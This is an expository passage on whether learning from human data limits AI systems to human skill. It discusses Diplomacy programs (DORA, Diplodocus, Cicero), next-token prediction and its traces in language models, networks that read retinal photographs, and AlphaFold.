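Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. Its training resembled AlphaGo Zero's, but the search had to handle simultaneous moves and, on many turns, more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. DORA searched one turn ahead, over a small set of promising orders. It also tried changing the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time, because completely random combinations are almost never good.

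In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top players from a Diplomacy website and scored 87%, or 78% after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. The players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand.

In theory, self-play can work well in such a game. When one player's gain is always the other's loss and the game is balanced, some strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Suitable self-play methods approach this strategy with enough computing power, and a program that found it wouldn't need to know anything about how people play.

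Bakhtin and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat DORA, and the best of them won 90.5% of its games. That program started from DORA's networks and practised against a fixed copy of DORA, so it could look for weaknesses that top human players hadn't found. DORA had beaten those players easily, but it was still vulnerable to an opponent that played in an unfamiliar way, because self-play had prepared it mainly for the kinds of play that its own copies produced.

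In seven-player Diplomacy, DORA was very good at playing with copies of itself but below average with players who behaved more like people. Bakhtin and colleagues put one DORA in games with six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games. DORA scored 11.0%, less than an even share of one seventh, or 14.3%. When they put one SearchBot among six DORAs, SearchBot scored only 1.1%.

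The reason is that allies have to coordinate. Suppose two players could attack a third from either the north or the south, and the attack succeeds only if one moves and the other supports that same move. A group whose players always attack from the north does as well as one whose players always attack from the south. But a player who switches groups and keeps their old habit fails every time, even though that habit was the best possible one in their original group.

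The mismatch also occurred between programs. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA a second time with a different random start, each version scored only about 3 to 8% in games with six copies of the other. Both had learned from the same rules by the same method, so their conventions must have depended partly on chance. More practice against copies of itself wouldn't teach a program which conventions strangers use.

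### Keeping self-play close to human play

Starting from human games only partly solved the problem. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a program that began by imitating people drifted away from human play during self-play, and its predictions of human moves got worse as training went on.

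They therefore put human play into the target and kept it there. First they trained a network to imitate human players and left it unchanged. During self-play, a player then tried to maximise

reward − λ × (distance from the imitator's probabilities)

The distance is a standard measure called the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. λ sets the size of the penalty for playing differently from people. The best probability for each move is proportional to *h* × exp(*Q*/λ), where *h* is the imitator's probability for the move and *Q* is its expected reward.

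For example, suppose people choose a usual move 90% of the time, with an expected reward of 0.30, and an unusual move 10% of the time, with an expected reward of 0.35. If λ is 0.1, the player chooses the usual move about 85% of the time, because the unusual one isn't enough of an improvement. If λ is 0.01, the player chooses the usual move only about 6% of the time.

The resulting program, Diplodocus, plans as if each player might have one of several values of λ. Higher values keep a player closer to human habits, and lower values put more weight on winning. For its own moves it uses a very low value, so it looks for the best reply while expecting the others to play much as people do. On the opening turn it uses a higher value, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

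Bakhtin and colleagues then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. The table also gives results from games among programs only. An even share is again 14.3%.

| Program | Use of human games | Score with other programs | Score with six people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
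| DNVI | As a starting point | 15% | Not in the tournament |
| BRBot | To practise against an imitation of people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | As a weaker constraint during self-play | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | As a stronger constraint during self-play | 28% | 27% |

In ratings adjusted for opponents' strength, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA ranked 32nd and scored 13%, about what an average player would get. It did much worse than in the two-player game.

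Each program played only 50 games, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. Three expert players also judged the programs' moves without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Human games have a different role in Diplomacy than in Go. A good Go move is good whether or not people would play it, so human games are only a guide to good moves, and AlphaGo Zero played better without them. In seven-player Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on what six other people will do. Human games therefore contain information about the problem, much as the rules do, and a program trained without them learns to solve a different problem. This probably explains why AlphaGo Master could start from human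 games and then move away from them, while DNVI lost information it needed about how people play.

It also means that using human data doesn't have to limit a system to human skill. Diplodocus-High stayed good at predicting people's moves during training while its play improved a lot. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021) reported even before DORA that SearchBot, which learned from human games and looked one turn ahead, ranked in the top 2% of players on a Diplomacy website.

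### Cicero, which also had to negotiate

In the full game, players negotiate in private messages, so the human conventions a program must learn include a language. A program that learned only by playing against itself might invent an efficient code that nobody else could read. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, therefore trained the language part of their program, Cicero, on text from the internet and then on messages between human players. They had records of 125,261 online games. About 40,000 of these included messages, almost 13 million in total.

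Imitating these messages would have taught Cicero to write like an ordinary player, but would not have ensured that its messages served a plan. So the team used a separate planning component, which had learned, like Diplodocus, by self-play with a penalty for straying from human play. The planner predicted what everyone would do, based on the board and the conversations, and chose Cicero's moves. It then passed the language model intended moves for Cicero and the message's recipient, and the language model wrote a message to fit them. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would have been bad strategy.

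To teach the language model to follow a plan, the team had to label millions of old messages with the moves their writers had in mind. The moves that players went on to make were unreliable labels, because players lie and change their minds. So the team trained another model on cases in which players seemed to be telling the truth, and used it to infer the moves that each message implied. Experts later rated the language model's unfiltered messages in 126 situations and judged 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a version that was given neither the plan nor the board.

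Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Meta, which built it, says it faced 82 people. The other players didn't know it was a program. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. By Cunningham's standards, that makes it clearly better than the average person but not better than the best one.

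## Language models trained to predict human text

Cicero's messages came from a language model that, like today's chatbots, first learned to predict text from the internet. A base model learns from far more writing than anyone could read, but people wrote nearly all of it. A system that only learns to continue what people write would presumably end up no cleverer than they are, though this depends on what it takes to predict text well.

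### The next-token target

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then makes the token that actually came next more likely in that position and moves on to the following token (McGoldrick, 2026, *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*). Nobody has to label the text, because it already shows which token comes next.

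As with the chess models, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Suppose the model gave the next three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, with an average of 1.39. Researchers often convert this average to perplexity by raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power, which here gives 4. This means the model did as well as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time.

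Perplexity can't fall to 1, which would mean perfect prediction. After "The coin landed on", a model can't do better on average than giving heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, however much it knows. But it can keep lowering its perplexity for a long time by getting better at arithmetic, geography or working out what a particular writer thinks.

Designers train the model only to predict text, but it learns other tasks because they help it predict. For example, people on puzzle forums write hints in a simple cipher. A model that predicts their posts well has to learn something about the cipher, even if none of its designers has thought about ciphers. Samuel had to reprogram his system for each new application, but a language model's users can ask it to translate a sentence or write a program. The scope claim is therefore false for language models if "task" means something like translation.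 It's true only in the sense that all these tasks involve producing text.

### Yudkowsky's argument that predicting can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a model may need more intelligence to predict a text than a person needed to write it. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) He imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes.

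One line might be "8633, 89, 97". The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but the predictor gets 8633 first and has to find its factors. If we treat each number as one token, a model that can predict only that a two-digit prime comes next can do no better than spread its probability evenly over all 21 of them. Its penalty is then about 3.04. A model that can factor 8633 has a penalty close to zero. A computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to manage this either. He argues that the writer's ability doesn't limit how hard the text is to predict.

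The same is true of more ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper records how an experiment turned out, which the researchers didn't know until they had done it. News reports describe events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People also spend hours or days on a piece of writing, while a model has to predict each token with a fixed and fairly small number of calculation steps.

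Yudkowsky also argues that making a mistake takes no skill, but predicting which mistake someone else will make requires knowing that person very well. He compares a language model to an actress who can guess a character's errors and perform them without being as error-prone herself.

Some text on the internet also records the work of machines, such as games between chess programs that are stronger than any person. A model would predict the moves better if it could play that well. The chess ability of whoever posted the games has no effect on how hard the moves are to predict.

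Predicting everything people write would take more than simulating the writers. Simulating a columnist, which takes no more than human ability, could be enough to predict an opinion column. But even a perfect simulation of a scientist on the day before an experiment wouldn't give the model the result, because the scientist didn't know it yet. To predict the results section, the model would need information about the experiment that the scientist didn't have.

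### What the critics dispute

Critics of the post mostly accept that the target keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but they doubt that much follows from this about real models. One critic imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, in strongly encrypted form. Perfect play would be extraordinarily hard because it would require breaking the encryption, but a program trained on the game would probably just win a third of the time. We can therefore infer little about a system from the difficulty of a perfect score when its own score is far from perfect.

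Real networks have limited size, data and computing time. Since training lowers the average penalty, it should favour patterns that are common and fairly easy to learn. Lists of enormous primes are rare, and predicting them takes more computation than a model can do, so trying to learn them would barely lower the average penalty. When people make a mistake systematically, the easiest way to predict it may be to reproduce the faulty reasoning behind it, but random mistakes are unpredictable.

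Yudkowsky also called it a "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT's task is harder than being a human. Critics answered that human brains also predict what the eyes and ears will take in next, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting all text perfectly. To compare the tasks fairly, one would have to specify how well each must be done. GPT-4 predicts text better than people could, but it couldn't live a human life as well as they do.

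In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky endorsed a more modest reading, that fully mastering the task is harder than matching human performance at it. The commenter who proposed this reading noted that the same is true of practically all tasks, including chess and calculating digits of pi. This version of the argument is sound and removes one reason to believe the ceiling claim, but it isn't evidence that any particular model has surpassed or will surpass human performance.

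People also disagree about how models make their predictions. To forecast how a news story will end, we could ask a model for the ending directly, or have it predict what a person would write while thinking the question through step by step. If the step-by-step forecast is better, much of the model's ability probably consists of useful reasoning steps it copied from people. A better direct forecast would mean the model has probably found patterns that people haven't put into words. The critic who proposed this comparison expected each method to be better in some ways. A model that depends mostly on copied steps would have a harder time getting far beyond the people it copied, although it could still gain from combining what it copied from many people, as the chess model did.

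The training target alone can't settle whether human skills limit what a language model can learn. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post complained that its title describes what GPTs are, while its argument covers only what they are trained to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* responds to people who dismiss language models as mere predictors. It argues that people are also predictors at that level of description, since their brains predict their next sensory input, and that this doesn't tell us how people or language models think.

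### People and models at the same task

For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) paid 60 people to play a prediction game on a website. Players saw random passages of web text, guessed the next token, saw the right one, and then guessed the one after that.

Players were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about 1,400 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, still did better than every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

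The game wasn't entirely fair to the players, because they weren't used to dividing text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. This may be because people had struggled with word fragments, but the filter also removed many rare names, which models may predict better than people do.

Models learn to give a probability for every possible next token, rather than to guess a single one. Nobody could fill in 50,000 probabilities, so a second experiment used comparisons to infer them. In it, 54 people saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one produced by GPT-2 small, and said how likely each token was to be the real one.

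A player's comparisons between words can be converted into a probability. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the next word is "cat". If a player thinks "dog" is half as likely as "cat" and "car" a quarter as likely, the player's probability for "cat" is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.57. With a real vocabulary, most tokens are so unlikely that they hardly change the sum. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore asked only about tokens drawn from GPT-2 small's predictions, and corrected for how often each token would be drawn.

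People did worse than GPT-2 small by this measure too. But the method assumes that people can express their confidence accurately as percentages. Some players found the scoring confusing, and all had to choose from 11 fixed percentages, so part of the gap may come from the method. Shlegeris and colleagues say they have no precise measure of human perplexity, only reasonable evidence that it is high.

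On the first test, a small model met Cunningham's strong standard against this group of players. Shlegeris and colleagues think that with enough practice some people might beat medium-sized models, but that even the best are very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text and much worse than people at writing it. This supports the idea that the two are different skills, and it shows that a model can be superhuman at its training task and still be poor at a closely related one. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect whether the text is coherent. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have outperformed people partly by storing more general knowledge than a person can, and that they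 could still be poor at planning.

Planning matters more when a model writes than when it learns. During training, the model always continues a real text, but in use it continues its own output. An early mistake can therefore lead to situations that were rare in its training text, as when a driving program drifts out of its lane.

### What the training target leaves behind

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) examines how next-token training affects a model's behaviour on other tasks. Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it. The paper's approach comes from biology. The human body plan evolved for walking on four legs, which is one reason walking on two gives people back pain. If next-token training leaves similar traces in language models, those traces should appear when people use the models for other tasks.

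Researchers predicted that a language model would be more accurate when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. One such task was decoding rot-13, a cipher people use to hide puzzle hints. It moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "come" becomes "pbzr". Each coded message has one correct solution, which the same simple procedure finds whether or not the message makes sense.

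A model that followed this procedure perfectly would not need probabilities. But if imperfect decoding leaves some uncertainty about the letters, the model's answer depends on both how well each possible answer fits the coded text and how likely that answer is as English. Suppose the coded sentence means "Well, if they don't code, so be it." The letters fit "code" 20 times better than "come", but "come" is 100 times more likely in that sentence. The odds then favour "come" by 100 to 20, or five to one, and the model gives the wrong answer. If the letters fitted "code" 10,000 times better, the odds would favour "code" by 100 to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that good text prediction should produce behaviour that looks like this calculation, not that models literally do it.

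To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site and made two less likely versions of each. For the first, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length. For the second, they also shuffled the words, producing sequences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They then gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several tasks whose correct answers were these sentences. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy for the most and least likely answers. The answers in the last task were common and rare words instead of sentences.

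| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message in rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

The mistakes also fit the explanation. When McCoy and colleagues replaced one word of a sentence with a similar but implausible one before encoding it, both models gave the plausible word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about collaborating with otters as one about collaborating with others. With a less common cipher, in which letters move 10 places, its answers sometimes had almost nothing to do with the message, and one was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

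People also tend to see the word they expect, but someone who can decode one message by counting letters should be able to decode any other, including nonsense. GPT-4 could not do this, and poor spelling does not explain why, because it spelled 99.9% of a list of 1,000 words correctly.

The models also did worse on rare versions of a task than on common ones. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. McCoy and colleagues estimate that alphabetical order is about 150 times more common on the internet. Texts mention ascending and descending order for numbers about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on those tasks. These results are weaker evidence than the cipher results that the training target affects performance, because almost any learner does better with more practice, whatever its target. The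 preference for likely answers is more closely connected to a target that rewards putting high probability on likely text.

McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts that didn't tell the models to work step by step, and they point out that better prompts can raise accuracy a lot. They claim that some examples are harder for language models than others, not that models can't get the harder ones right.

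### Whether training on reasoning removes the effect

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that had also been trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before it answers. The same team tested it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). On the rot-13 cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. o1 did almost as well on the least likely answers as GPT-4 had on the most likely, but its accuracy still varied greatly with how likely the answer was.

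At first, the effect of task rarity nearly disappeared in o1. It was right 99.9% of the time when asked to make a word from the second letters of a list of words, and 100% of the time when asked to use the first letters, which is the usual version. But o1 almost always passed both versions, so the test couldn't reveal much. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 again did better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse.

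They also counted the tokens that o1 produced before answering. It used far more for the second-letter task than for the first-letter task, even though it was almost equally accurate at both. It also tended to use more when the right answer was unlikely text. The extra reasoning probably hid some of the difficulty without removing it.

The gap might narrow in this way because, in the odds calculation, the likelihood of the answer matters less as a model gets better at working out what the letters mean. For a model that never made an error, it wouldn't matter at all. If so, the training target mostly affects how a model behaves when it is unsure. McCoy and colleagues suggest that adding a component that runs code might help, since a program that shifts letters works the same way whether or not the result is good English.

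The preview of o1 is now two years old, and much stronger models have replaced it, so these percentages may no longer hold. The results are good evidence that the training target affected the models of 2023 and 2024, including those that had also been trained in other ways. They don't measure how much of that effect remains in current models, especially when those models can run code.

### Language models as a cultural technology

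GPT-4's habit of falling back on famous quotations is what one might expect from a system whose main strength is passing on what people have already written. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued for a broader version of this view in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They compare large models to writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. They think it's a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents in the making.

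A market price, for example, reflects what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product but doesn't understand anything. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a language model is cleverer than a person. An earlier paper by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), compares this to asking whether a university's library is intelligent. The paper contrasts transmitting knowledge with finding out the truth, which people do by looking at the world, acting on it and changing their minds when the results surprise them.

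Part of their evidence came from a test of whether models could find new uses for familiar objects. In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass. The choices include a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot with a round base, which would work. Children aged three to seven and adults usually chose the object that would work. Language models were nearly as good as people at saying which objects normally go together, but worse at choosing the useful one. The models also had trouble using a written record of trials to work out which objects made a machine light up. Young children can solve this kind of problem by experimenting.

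This is a real difference between knowing what people usually do with an object and understanding what could be done with it. However, the models were from 2023 or earlier, and the paper's subtitle says that models can't do what children do "(yet)". A gap in scores at one time can't show a permanent limit on learning from text.

The comparison with a library also leaves out GPT-4's ability to apply a procedure to new material, at least some of the time. GPT-4 must have learned such a procedure, because it put more than half of its shuffled lists of words back in order, although almost certainly nobody had ever written those lists down. Defenders of the cultural view can fairly reply that people had written down the procedure too, and that GPT-4 was much less reliable where there were few examples of it. But if recombining what people have recorded includes applying their methods to new problems,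 it covers much of what human experts do at work.

Another reply is that human records contain information that no human knows. Cunningham's unnoticed cycle in the records of the night sky is a hypothetical example.

The cultural view also supports the ceiling claim less than it first seems to. Like MYCIN, a language model would be limited to its contributors' combined knowledge and whatever follows from it, but it has far more contributors than MYCIN had.

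Finally, the view fits base models better than the chatbots people now use. McGoldrick points out that a base model learns only from existing text, while developers now also have models write new attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed. Those attempts build on what people have written, but training rewards any attempt that works, even if nobody has written anything like it.

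## Eye scans and proteins, learned from measurements instead of human answers

Language models learn about the world mostly from what people have written, but other networks learn from measurements. For example, a network learning to guess people's ages from photographs can get the right answers from their dates of birth. Nobody has to be good at guessing ages, so the claim that human skill sets a ceiling hardly applies. Such networks are still limited by what people measured and how.

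### Age and sex from a photograph of the eye

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on almost 1.8 million of these photographs from 284,335 patients. Most came from EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a large health study. The labels were facts about the patients, such as age, sex and blood pressure.

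The researchers then tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS. The table compares the networks' average errors for the UK group with the errors from guessing the group's average every time.

| | Network's error | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg |
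| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 |

AUC measures how well the network predicts yes-or-no facts. For sex, it is the chance that the network rates a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman. Guessing gives 0.5, and the network scored 0.97 in both groups. It scored 0.71 for telling smokers from non-smokers.

These results surprised eye doctors, but they weren't yet useful in medicine. Another network predicted who would have a heart attack or similar event within five years, with an AUC of 0.70. Predictions from five ordinary facts about the patient, including age and blood pressure, had an AUC of 0.72, and so did a standard European risk calculator. Combining the network's prediction with the calculator's was no better than using the calculator alone. Only 105 of the patients tested had such an event, so these figures are uncertain.

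### What eye doctors can see

Poplin and colleagues didn't ask eye doctors to make the same predictions, but later researchers asked them to predict a person's sex. In Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, put a quiz online with a tutorial, 50 practice photographs and 50 test photographs. The roughly 200 people who finished it averaged 54% correct, and the ophthalmologists among them did no better than the rest. The best participants scored around 70%, while the researchers' own network scored 82.9%. The network's result would meet Cunningham's strong standard, but only against people who had just started learning the task.

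Finding out what the network uses to make its predictions is harder. Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that mattered most to a prediction. For predictions of sex, 78% of the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller networks than the ones that made the best predictions, and a heat map shows where a clue is, not what it is. *Mask of Truth*, a study of networks that read medical images, warns that a network can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature.

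Dieck et al. list some of their colleagues' guesses, including traces of mascara. They tested a more serious guess, that the retina might show a pattern because each cell in a woman's body normally switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so wouldn't have this pattern, but the network classified 33 of 36 of their photographs as female, so the researchers rejected the idea. They then covered small parts of other photographs with grey squares to see when the network's answer changed. This drew their attention to the angles between blood vessels near the optic disc, which became the main clue in the quiz.

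Delavari and colleagues used pictures of their network's workings only as a source of ideas. They listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes and measured them in 100 new photographs. Nine held up, and five of those also held up in another 400 photographs. For example, men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and a darker area around the optic disc. After a short training session on these five differences, the ophthalmologists were much better at telling the sexes apart. The training drew on a network that had learned nothing from experts about this task. The five differences may explain only part of the network's accuracy.

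### Whether the clue is in the eye or in the data

A network may also succeed by using a quirk of the data set. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health trained networks to tell from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC for beer was 0.73, slightly higher than Poplin's figure for smoking. Knee X-rays don't show what people drink, so the networks must have used something correlated with it, such as differences between the places that took the X-rays.

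The usual check is to test the network on data from somewhere else. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on UK Biobank photographs and tested it on photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, which used a different camera. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Nearly all of the loss was in patients with disease at the fovea, the centre of the retina. The network was right 69.4% of the time for these patients and 85.4% of the time for the others. This suggests the network was using the eye's anatomy, because a network that relied on a quirk of the old camera should have done worse on both groups.

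The network was still right 77% of the time on photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. Korot and colleagues think it picked up faint differences that people can't see, but it could also have used a clue unrelated to anatomy that remained in the poor photographs.

Testing a network on outside data can't rule out every shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that networks for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied mostly on shortcuts, and that the same shortcuts can work on outside data.

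A network can also seem to predict one trait when it is using real features of the eye to detect another. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues trained networks on eye photographs from 3,000 people in Qatar for *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (2020). They matched Poplin's AUC of 0.97 for sex, and their testosterone network explained 54% of the variation between people. Men have much more testosterone than women, so a network that recognised only sex would do well on this test. When they trained separate networks on women and on men, these explained only 3% and 4% of the variation. A network trained on half of the mixed data still explained 48%, so the smaller samples weren't the main reason for the drop.

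The evidence for blood pressure is less clear. The network explained 40% of the variation in systolic pressure overall but only 4% among people over 50, so some of its success probably came from recognising age. It did beat a formula that used only age and sex. The evidence is strongest for sex, since several groups found the signal in different countries with different cameras, though its strength varies. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports another group's AUC of 0.80.

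*Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* makes a version of the scope claim about such networks, saying they can find only what experts defined in advance. This is true of their outputs, since Poplin's networks could output only the facts on the researchers' list and could not have identified an unknown disease. But nobody had defined the clues the networks used, and most eye doctors didn't know that the scans contained any clues to a patient's sex.

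### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape can take months or years. By 2021, laboratories had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions whose amino-acid sequences were known. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version of DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence.

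AlphaFold takes in a protein's sequence along with related sequences from other organisms. *Starting at Go*, an account of the field, explains that amino acids which touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, even if they are far apart on the chain. Suppose position 12 is usually positively charged and position 80 negatively charged. If position 80 is positive in the few species where position 12 is negative, the two probably attract each other and sit side by side. AlphaFold's designers hid some of the amino acids in the related sequences and trained it to fill them in, which encouraged it to learn this pattern without being given a formula.

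They did build in some geometry. The network keeps a description of every pair of amino acids, and it updates each description using the pairs that the two amino acids form with a third. The distances in such a triangle limit one another, so if A is 5 units from B and B is 6 units from C, A can't be more than 11 units from C. A later part of the network treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with a position and a direction. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves them step by step. The chain can come apart along the way, which lets the network adjust every part at once.

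Training mainly compares the predicted positions of the atoms with the measured ones. It does this from the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn, so each atom has to be in the right place relative to its neighbours. AlphaFold learned from the measured structures how to form hydrogen bonds. Jumper and colleagues note that it forms them well, even though no part of the program scores it for doing so.

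AlphaFold also learned from its own predictions. A first version predicted the shapes of about 350,000 proteins, and the team kept its most confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from these predictions and the rest from measurements. This improved AlphaFold considerably, whereas Mirchandani's robots gained little from training on their own successes. One likely reason is that the new network was often given only part of a protein or fewer related sequences, so it had to reach the same answer from less information.

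### The blind test in 2020

Every two years, researchers test such programs on structures that laboratories have just measured but not published. In 2020 AlphaFold's typical error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who had helped to assess the entries, called the result "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. According to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold's predictions were about as good as laboratory measurements.

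Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had published after its training data ended, excluding any that closely resembled a protein in that data. The typical error was 1.46 ångströms, so AlphaFold had learned something that applied to new proteins.

### What the measured structures leave out

Jumper and colleagues say that AlphaFold is trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public collection of measured structures. This often helps, as in one test protein where AlphaFold correctly positioned the atoms that hold a zinc ion, although it doesn't predict the ion itself. Structures in the collection often include such ions, so the network learned shapes that leave room for them.

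But a protein may take shapes other than the one most likely to be in the collection. Suppose a protein is open half the time and closed the other half, but the closed form is easier to measure and makes up nine of every ten published structures. The target would then favour the closed form, and a user who gets that answer would learn nothing about the open form or how the protein moves between the two. DeepMind's companion paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, reports that only 35% of human proteins had an entry, often for just a fragment. It adds that proteins with disordered parts, or ones that easily change shape, can be harder to measure, so a network trained on these structures will have fewer examples of the proteins that move most.

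The 2021 program had two other weaknesses. It was much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known related sequences. It also did poorly when a chain got its shape almost entirely from contact with different chains, because it modeled only one chain at a time. DeepMind has since extended AlphaFold to groups of molecules, and AlphaFold 3 (2024) can predict a protein together with DNA or a drug, so the second weakness may be much smaller now. But later versions still learn mainly from measured structures, so they have little to learn from when laboratories have rarely measured a type of contact.

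This is good evidence for the target claim. AlphaFold's answers are biased towards what laboratories can measure, much as GPT-4's were biased towards what people tend to write.

### Why people had missed these patterns

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that three limits shape human intelligence. People have less than a million hours to learn, they have one brain each, and they can't copy what they know directly into another brain. Machines can have more data and computing power, and can copy what they learn. Griffiths's examples include Go and the Rubik's cube, but his argument also helps explain the eye-scan and protein cases.

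The limit on human time is clearest for proteins. One of AlphaFold's sequence collections covers 2.2 billion sequences, and a person reading one a second without a break would need about 70 years to finish. Lack of time explains less about why doctors can't tell a patient's sex from an eye photograph. A doctor who looked at one photograph a minute for eight hours a day could get through all the photographs in Poplin's study in about ten years, and eye doctors already know the sex of the patients they examine.

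The limit on computation probably matters more there. Griffiths says people cope with it by breaking problems into parts and setting subgoals, while a machine can choose a Go move for a small advantage many steps later. Similarly, a person looks for one or two features they can name, while a network can add up many faint ones. A clue that is right 54% of the time is almost useless alone, but a majority vote among 101 such clues would be right about 79% of the time if they were independent. Real clues overlap, so the gain would be smaller. Doctors also had no reason to look for these clues, since they could see whether the patient was a man or a woman. The ophthalmologists in Delavari's study improved quickly once someone told them what to look for.

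Griffiths also points out that people have to learn from little data, so they need good starting assumptions, whereas engineers can often collect more data. AlphaFold's designers couldn't do that, because determining each new structure might take a laboratory months or years. They built some assumptions about geometry and physics into the network, and Jumper and colleagues credit these with helping it learn far more efficiently from the structures it had.

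## Human ratings and point scores as training targets

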